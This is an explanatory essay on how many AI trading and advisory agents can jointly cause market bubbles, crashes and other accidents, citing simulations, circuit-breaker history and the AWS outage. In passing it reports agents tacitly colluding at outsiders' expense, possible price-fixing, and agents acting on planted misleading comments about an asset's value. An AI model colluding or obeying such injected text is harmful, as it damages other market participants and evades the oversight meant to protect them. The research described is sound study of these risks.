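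Language models trade with general knowledge, including knowledge of what an asset should be worth. In *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025), this made them much steadier traders than people. They could buy a share that paid 0.4 or 1 each period with equal probability, or hold cash at 5 per cent interest. The share was worth 14 throughout, because its average payment of 0.7 divided by the interest rate of 0.05 is 14, and the experimenters bought back every share at that price at the end. Human traders in this kind of market often create bubbles, in which the price rises far above the asset's value and then falls.

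In markets of 20 copies of one model, the typical distance between the price and 14 was about 0.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.9 for GPT-4o and 5.1 for GPT-3.5, the worst of the six models. The average price in the human markets was typically about 21 away from 14. The models' strategies also varied less than people's. Similar strategies do no harm if the traders' shared estimate is right, but copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro traded the share well below 14 much of the time. When Henning and colleagues mixed all six models, the price stayed near 14 in two of three markets, and the third formed a bubble smaller than people usually produce.

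These models are now old. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, in a market where six agents forecast a price for 50 periods. The agents' forecasts determine the price:

price now = (average forecast for the next period + 3) / 1.05.

If all six forecast 60, the price is 60, which is what the asset is worth. If they all forecast 100, the price is about 98. A shared forecast therefore brings the price close to the forecast, unlike in the El Farol problem, where a shared forecast leads people to act in ways that make it wrong.

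Knowing an asset's true value doesn't help an agent if its peers ignore that value. The agents earn up to 1,300 points a period for accurate price forecasts and nothing if they are wrong by more than 7. Suppose the true value is 60 but five agents keep forecasting 100. If the sixth forecasts 60, the price is about 92 and that agent earns nothing. If it also forecasts 100, it earns about 1,204 points.

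When every trader in a market was a copy of the same model, the outcome depended on the model. Some of the most advanced models settled on a price of 60, some weaker models formed no bubbles but did not forecast rationally, and others drove the price to more than five times the asset's value. In mixed markets, the same set of models could produce a stable price in one run and repeated bubbles in the next. Bubbles sometimes formed even when most of the agents came from models that did not form bubbles on their own.

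When the advanced models traded among trend followers, they stopped forecasting from the asset's value and began to follow trends too. This could earn them more than their less sophisticated peers, but it could also make prices more volatile. Gemini 3 Flash, for instance, appeared to reason about what the others would forecast, and raised both its profits and the market's volatility. Greater ability therefore improved the first two measures of competence, predicting peers and responding well to them, but made the joint result worse. The set-up favours this outcome because agents earn points for accurate forecasts, and when a bubble bursts they only miss out on points.

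The type of AI trader can matter as much as its ability. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) published an interview about a study in which AI investors could withdraw their money from a fund early. Investors that used Q-learning tended to act together and often made the wrong choice, such as all withdrawing. Those that used language models stayed closer to what economic theory recommends and did not overreact, but their group behaviour was harder to predict.

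### How far AI agents trade in real markets

In late 2026, AI agents that decide for themselves what to buy and sell still seem uncommon in large financial firms. Human traders interviewed in *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) expect to keep their jobs for a while because agents could go rogue and personal relationships are valuable. They have an interest in believing this, but other industry reports give a similar picture. *AI Expands Scope of Buy-Side Trading* (Lyudvig, 2026) describes an investment firm, Acadian, where AI helps carry out trades under human oversight. *Quants like Andrew Ang are making the case for AI agents* (Mannix, 2026) presents agents as helping human managers analyse investments and risks.

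AI is more common in the tools around trading. Graham (2026) reported in *Agents are invading. Will it stick?* that agentic features were becoming commonplace in the software that capital-market firms use daily. Firms may also exaggerate their use of AI. In *An agentic bank?*, Alexander and Xiao (2026) advise scepticism about banks' claims to have adopted AI, because there is no clear definition of what counts as adoption and no good way to measure the benefit.

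Programs that learn from experience are already used in narrower roles. Dou and colleagues mention that the SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning, which includes Q-learning, and that some digital platforms run trading bots that use it. Nobody outside the firms knows how many such programs there are or how often they trade with one another. Goldstein notes that there are no available data on which traders use which algorithms, so researchers can't yet check whether real AI traders hold back, crowd or spoil one another's learning as the simulated ones do.

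## Whether capable agents can avoid joint accidents they cannot foresee

AI agents that predict one another badly may still avoid accidents. A driver in fog can't see the other cars, but he can slow down, and capable agents might take similar precautions.

### An argument in six premises

The argument that very capable AI agents could still cause accidents together runs as follows:

1. Many capable AI agents act in the same environment.
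2. They are about equally fast, so no agent can simulate all the others or wait to see what they do.
3. They are tightly coupled, so one agent's action changes what the others face before anybody can step in.
4. No agent can forecast the joint dynamics well enough to tell which of its ordinary actions would help to cause an accident.
5. Some of these accidents do harm that nobody can undo.
6. The agents have no way of staying safe without such a forecast.

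If all six are true, very capable agents could together cause a catastrophe that none of them wanted or saw coming.

The conclusion doesn't follow without premise 6, which is easy to overlook. Engineers can design houses that survive most earthquakes even though nobody can forecast the date of one.

Premise 5 rules out learning by trial and error. If an irreversible accident has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, the chance of at least one in 50 years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent.

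*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts failures among AI agents by the agents' incentives. Agents with compatible goals may fail to coordinate, agents with clashing goals may come into conflict, and agents may collude when others need them to compete. The six premises mainly describe failures to coordinate. But a remedy for one kind of failure can make another worse. For example, competing sellers that can talk to one another may avoid misunderstandings, but they can also fix prices more easily.

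### Holding back when unsure

An agent that can't predict its peers may at least know that it can't. It could then refuse to act unless it was confident that nothing would go badly wrong. For example, an agent that helps run a power grid could delay connecting a new power station while other agents were making large changes.

Stopping works when doing nothing is safe, as it usually is with a power station that can wait an hour. But other agents may depend on an agent to keep going. In the flash crash of 2010, many firms that supplied liquidity paused at about the same time, and their pauses contributed to the crash. To know whether stopping is safe, an agent has to predict how many of its peers are about to stop too, which is the kind of forecast it cannot make.

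The danger is greatest when agents share a threshold. Suppose 100 small generators each disconnect to protect themselves when the grid's frequency falls below 49.5 hertz. A dip to 49.45 disconnects all 100. If their thresholds were spread evenly between 49.0 and 49.5, the same dip would disconnect only ten, and the operator would have some time to respond.

Competition can also make caution unprofitable. Suppose 20 firms run agents in the same market, and each year there is a 10 per cent chance of a joint accident that would cost each firm 30. A firm can pay 1 a year to make its agent more cautious, which lowers the chance by half a percentage point. This saves the firm only 0.005 × 30 = 0.15 a year on average, so it has no reason to pay. If all 20 firms paid, the risk would disappear, and each would save an average of 3 a year at a cost of 1. Smarter agents would not solve this problem,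 because paying for caution would still cost each firm more than it saved that firm.

### Varying the agents or varying their rules

Agents that differ are less likely to stop, sell or surge together, but using AI models from several companies may not provide enough variety. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then compared the rest. The remaining choices were more alike in pairs of models that scored higher on general tests of ability. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference.

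They estimate that averaging over any number of such models would still leave about half of the variance in a single model's leftover choices. The link with ability is less certain than the reported significance levels suggest, because the 21 pairs come from only seven models and one unusual model would affect six pairs.

The models' similarity did no harm when they had good information. In a market simulated by Ross and colleagues, prices followed the true value more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The researchers then gave every agent eight comments a round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 per cent too high and telling the agent to trade on a lower figure. When all the traders were language models, the pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. The agents were partly just following instructions, so the result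 is better evidence of how far shared misinformation can spread than of poor judgement.

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, tested several kinds of variety in a simulation of AI advisers that manage money for many clients. Each adviser forms a view of 20 shares, chooses a portfolio, runs a risk check and trades. Half of the advisers follow a volatility target, selling shares when prices become more erratic. Three in ten follow a drawdown control, halving a client's investment in shares once the client has lost more than 15 per cent. Clients also consult their advisers more often after large price moves. In the standard case, the advisers manage 5 per cent of the market.

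The advisers' views are highly correlated, so adding clients does little to vary the advice. In Kohli's model, the average correlation between two advisers is about 0.49 at the chatbot market's present concentration, and millions of clients receive advice only as varied as that of two independent investors. If the market were divided among countless small AI companies, the equivalent number of independent investors would rise only to 3.5, because Kohli assumes, following Ross and colleagues, that AI models from different companies still largely agree.

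Kohli looked at how far the advisers' own trades pushed the whole market down over five days, and used the size of fall that only the worst 1 per cent of periods exceeded. The table shows how much each measure changed that figure, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Measure | Change in the worst falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal AI providers instead of one dominant provider | 0% (±5) |
| Much more personal advice | +6% (±3) |
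| Strong random noise in each adviser's views | +12% (±4) |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% (±6) |
| A daily cap on advisers' trading once it becomes heavy | −35% (±4) |
| Different risk-rule settings for different advisers | −52% (±6) |
| Spread trades, a cap and different settings together | −63% (±4) |

If the three successful measures had worked independently, together they would have left 0.76 × 0.65 × 0.48 ≈ 24 per cent of the original fall. They left 37 per cent, so their effects partly overlap.

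Varying the AI models didn't help because the advisers' views mostly moved money from one share to another. The whole market fell when the risk rules required many advisers to sell everything at once, and those rules were much the same whichever model an adviser used. In this simulation, the main cause of the worst falls was that advisers followed similar rules meant to protect their clients.

More varied views even made the worst falls slightly larger. In the model, a share's price moves with the square root of the imbalance between buying and selling. Suppose advisers with similar views have bought 4 units of share A and sold 4 of share B. If everyone then sells 1 more unit of each, A falls by √4 − √3 ≈ 0.27 and B by √5 − √4 ≈ 0.24. The same sale would make a share that nobody had traded fall by 1. When Kohli made price changes proportional to the imbalance, the effect became too weak to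 distinguish from zero.

Random noise failed because it made advisers trade for no good reason. Clients' portfolios turned over about 11 times a year instead of about once, which cost them roughly 2.3 percentage points a year. Random choice had beaten language models at sharing a scarce resource, where it decided who would act. In this case it changed the advisers' opinions instead, and they still sold together whenever the risk rules required it.

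Using several providers helped when only one of them went wrong. The market fell by 1.05 per cent when false news reached only the dominant provider, which had about 80 per cent of clients, but by 0.19 per cent when it reached only one of ten equal providers. When the false news reached every provider, the market fell by over 1.2 per cent with either set of providers.

How well even the successful measures work depends on which rule is causing the trouble. When all advisers used volatility targets, varying the settings reduced the worst falls by 65 per cent, and spreading trades reduced them by 19 per cent. When all advisers used drawdown controls, spreading trades reduced the worst falls by 34 per cent, and the effect of varying the settings was too small to distinguish from zero. So a firm that doesn't know what would cause the next accident could easily vary the wrong thing, for instance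 by replacing its language model but keeping its risk rule.

Kohli also replayed past crises with AI advisers managing 10 per cent of the market. The advisers deepened the rapid fall of 2020 by 8.6 percentage points, or by 2.5 with the three successful measures in place, though the second figure is very uncertain. In the slower decline of 2008 they slightly raised the market's lowest point, because they had sold early and begun to buy again before prices reached the bottom. They were therefore dangerous mainly when prices fell too quickly for their sales to be spread over time.

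These results come from a simulation of agents that follow fixed rules, and no data yet exist on real AI advisers at this scale. The simulation also leaves out other traders who might foresee the sales and could soften the fall by buying or deepen it by selling first. Kohli found no measurable cost to clients on average, but individual clients may still object to having different settings. Those whose advisers react first would probably sell at better prices, so everyone might want the most sensitive setting.

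### Rules that work without a forecast

An institution can sometimes make up for its members' ignorance. The very simple traders that Simon described came from experiments that Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder published in 1993. Their programs offered to buy or sell at random prices, and the only rule was that none could trade at a loss. With this rule, the markets captured nearly all the available profit, about as much as markets of human traders. Without it, the same programs did much worse, so most of the competence came from the market's rules.

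The finding has limits. Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten showed in 1997 that prices among such traders settle near the equilibrium only when the supply and demand curves are roughly symmetrical. Gode and Sunder's buyers also never resold what they bought, so their markets could not produce the selling spirals seen in a crash.

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts or limits trading when a price moves too far too fast. It can be applied without knowing why the price is moving. A halt interrupts any loop in which sales cause more sales, and gives people time to check their data and decide whether to buy. The five-second pause during the 2010 crash may have worked this way. Under the price limits that US regulators introduced after that crash, a share may trade only within a band around its average price over the last five minutes. If it stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in it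 pauses for at least five minutes.

On 24 August 2015 these pauses probably made matters worse. Shares opened sharply lower that morning after heavy falls in China, and many began trading late. An exchange-traded fund holds many shares but trades at its own price. Market makers normally keep that price close to the value of the shares by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. With many of the shares not trading, they could not work out what a fund was worth or protect themselves against losses, so they withdrew. SEC staff later counted 1,278 pauses in 471 funds and shares. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 briefly fell by about a quarter, while the index was down by only about 5 per cent.

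A circuit breaker can also cause the rush to sell that it is meant to stop. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted share trading for 15 minutes when the main index had fallen by 5 per cent, and closed the market for the day at 7 per cent. On 7 January the index fell 5 per cent soon after the opening. When trading resumed, the fall reached 7 per cent within a minute or two, and the market closed after less than a quarter of an hour of trading in total. China's securities regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

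The rule gave traders a reason to sell early, because anyone who waited might be unable to sell. More capable agents would recognise this sooner, so they might make a badly designed breaker more harmful. A larger gap between the thresholds reduces the pressure to sell early. In the United States, trading in all shares pauses after falls of 7 and 13 per cent, and stops for the day only after a fall of 20 per cent.

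Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, raised the possibility of market-wide guardrails in her June speech *Agents of change* (2026). These would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She also asked whether designers could build public policy objectives into the agents' goals. The Bank is working with the Bundesbank and an arm of the BIS on simulations to learn which design features lead agents to herd. Breeden proposed no rules, and said that trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. But she thought it unrealistic to rely on a person to check everything an agent does.

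The Bank of England's warnings have become stronger over the past year. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, told members of parliament that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets (journalist Les Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In November 2026 Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). The committee's own assessment that month considered what might happen when many agents respond to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

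A switch that turned off every AI trader would be risky if those traders supplied much of the market's liquidity, because they would all withdraw it at once. A cap on how much they trade may be safer. In Kohli's simulation, the tightest cap reduced the worst falls by 59 per cent but restricted trading on more than half of all days. A looser cap, combined with varied settings and spread trades, restricted trading on only 0.7 per cent of days.

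A regulator may also see a danger that no single agent can. Kohli simulated 240 markets with different kinds of advisers and calculated an index from the advisers' total trading, public prices and an estimate of how strongly trades move prices. The index explained 56 per cent of the variation in the worst falls over the following two and a half years, while the market share of the largest AI providers explained none. This suggests that premise 4 may understate what outside observers can detect, although the index indicates only how bad a fall could be, not when it will come.

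Every rule of this kind still depends on a measurable warning sign. A price limit works because a crash shows up in prices. If AI agents were about to cause a new kind of accident, perhaps nobody would know which quantity to limit.

### Agreements among agents

Agents that can communicate don't have to predict each other's choices. Many airliners carry devices that detect a possible collision and coordinate their instructions, so that one tells its pilots to climb and the other tells its pilots to descend. But the system fails if one crew follows different instructions. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing 71 people, after one crew obeyed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend while the other crew descended as their device advised.

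Large groups of AI agents may need agreements because they cooperate poorly without them. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) to write strategies for three games and turn them into code. Half of the strategies followed instructions to be selfish or similar, and half to be altruistic or similar. The agents couldn't communicate and saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round, not which ones.

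Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude and tended to copy users who earned more. After 2,000 generations, the results depended heavily on the size of the groups that played together. In the table, 0% is the worst possible group total and 100% is the best.

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying into a common pot | 65% | 4% |
| Contributing to prevent a disaster | 57% | 23% |
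| Harvesting a resource that regrows | 91% | 15% |

Part of the difference comes from the incentives, so a large group can do badly even if its members understand the game perfectly. In the first game, the pot is doubled and split equally. An agent that pays in 1 gets back 0.5 from its own contribution in a group of four, but only 0.03 in a group of 64. In the disaster game, at least half of the group must contribute. If each agent contributes with probability one half, the chance that one agent's decision settles the outcome is 38 per cent in a group of four and 10 per cent in a group of 64.

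The game with the regrowing resource comes closest to an irreversible accident. If all the agents harvest as much as they can in the first round, nothing is left and the resource never recovers. It can also disappear slowly, because under the game's regrowth formula the stock shrinks towards zero unless more than two thirds of the agents hold back in a typical round. Either can happen without any agent wanting it or doing anything unusual.

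The main obstacle was that users could earn more by switching to selfish agents, rather than a lack of ability. When all the strategies followed cooperative instructions, Claude's and GPT's harvested the resource well even in large groups, though Gemini's achieved only about half of the possible benefit in groups of 64. Selfish strategies would spread less easily if real users stayed loyal to a product or cared about more than their own earnings.

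Willis and colleagues suggest that large groups need reputations, ways of communicating or limits on what agents may do. Their experiments show why these measures might be necessary, but do not test whether the measures work. Their method produces each strategy as readable code, so a developer could check it for dangerous behaviour before using it.

Agreements can also do harm. AI traders that agree not to sell all at once could use the same channel to fix prices, and Dou and colleagues' traders learned to restrain their trading at outsiders' expense without communicating. Agents also need a shared standard before they can agree on anything. Breeden described AI companies and payment firms each developing their own protocols for agents to deal with one another and with shops, and asked how authorities could stop the system from splitting into closed networks. Agents on separate networks might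 affect the same market without being able to warn each other.

### One much faster system, or many copies

The argument changes if one system is far faster than the rest, because premise 2 no longer applies to that system. A system with 1,000 times the computing power of each of its 50 peers could, in principle, simulate all of them in real time using 5 per cent of its capacity. Its peers would be too slow to work out its forecast and act against it. It would still lack their private data, and chaos would still limit how far ahead it could predict. But further improvement would probably make its mistakes rarer, as the steady-world hypothesis predicts.

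The slower agents would be worse off, like the students who earned less when the trading programs in their market became faster. The main danger would also shift from an accident among equals to a mistake or a wrong goal in a system that nobody else could match or stop in time. This is closer to the danger that Marklund and colleagues describe.

If a second system of the same speed appeared, each would again have a peer it couldn't predict. Two such systems could still reach an agreement more easily than 50 agents, because they form only one pair, while 50 agents form 1,225.

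Most agents might also be copies directed by a central planner, which could solve many problems that defeat separate agents. If 100 copies want to enter a market with room for 60, the planner can number them and admit the first 60, without forecasts or random choices. No copy would gain from breaking the agreement, because they would all serve the same owner. But every copy would share the same flaws. Breeden mentions the faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike that disrupted many organisations at once in 2024.

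Programs with the same owner can also fail to coordinate. In October 2025, programs that belonged to one company and carried out one plan overwrote each other's work and caused a major outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other firms.

### How the AWS outage unfolded

The failure began in DynamoDB, a database that many of Amazon's other services depend on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that one program, the Planner, regularly made lists of the network addresses where customers' computers could reach the database. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, applied these lists. Each Enactor checked only once, before it started, that its list was newer than the one in use.

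On the evening of 19 October, one Enactor ran unusually slowly. A second Enactor applied a much newer plan, then began to delete old ones. Just then, the slow Enactor relied on an outdated check and overwrote the new plan with its old one. The second Enactor's clean-up process deleted this very old plan, although it was now in use. That removed every address for the database in the region and left the system in a state that none of the Enactors could repair.

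Engineers restored the addresses after about two and a half hours, but the outage continued for another twelve. The system that manages AWS's servers had lost contact with many of them. It tried to renew so many connections at once that attempts timed out, and the retries lengthened the queue. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart parts of the system.

Later, automatic health checks tested new servers before their network settings had arrived. The checks marked some healthy equipment as faulty and took it out of service, then returned it when the next check succeeded. This switching overloaded the checking system, which triggered an automatic response that removed more capacity. Customers' connections improved after engineers turned that response off.

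None of these programs was an AI agent. A better-timed check of the plan's age might have prevented the first failure, and to that extent the outage supports the steady-world hypothesis. But each program did roughly what its designers intended, and the harm came from how the programs' actions overlapped. The health checks also repeated a pattern from financial markets, in which a sensible precaution withdraws capacity when others need it most. In response, AWS planned to limit how much capacity a load balancer (a system that shares out traffic among servers) can remove when health checks fail, in effect adding a circuit breaker to a safety measure.

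### What carries over from markets

Markets are unusually exposed to joint accidents because one trader's action affects everyone else almost immediately through prices, and much of what a trader needs to predict is other traders' behaviour. A chemistry laboratory or a farm has fewer such connections. The share of an agent's difficulties that comes from its peers, *s* in the algebra of the two hypotheses, is probably lower in most places than on a stock exchange.

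Markets also have protections that other environments lack. Exchanges can cancel trades, as they did after the crash of 2010, but nobody can undo a death or a burnt-out transformer. An exchange also sees every order sent to it and can stop trading for an hour without doing much damage, whereas stopping a power grid or a hospital's computers for that long could itself be the accident that people want to prevent.

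Often no central body can stop the agents. Willis and colleagues mention programs that collected training data for language models from small websites where programmers share code. The programs requested so many pages at once that they took some of the sites down, as a deliberate attack would have done. Each company's program was only gathering text, but nobody could limit the total number of requests.

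Serious accidents caused jointly by many AI agents still seem rare. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) judged in November that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both individual AI agents and "multi-agent dynamics". It also warned that AI was linking financial firms more closely through shared technologies and providers. That would strengthen premise 3, and a failure at one provider could reach many firms before any could respond.

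People can also prepare for joint accidents by making the harm easier to undo, which weakens premise 5. Breeden asked whether important financial firms should keep completely separate backup systems, or be able to rebuild their core systems quickly from nothing. She also raised the idea of letting one institution take over another's basic functions during a disruption, as Ukraine's banks have planned to do since 2022. People can take such measures without knowing which agents will fail or why. But a backup that runs the same AI model as the main system may fail in the same way at the same time, and no backup can reverse physical damage or deaths.
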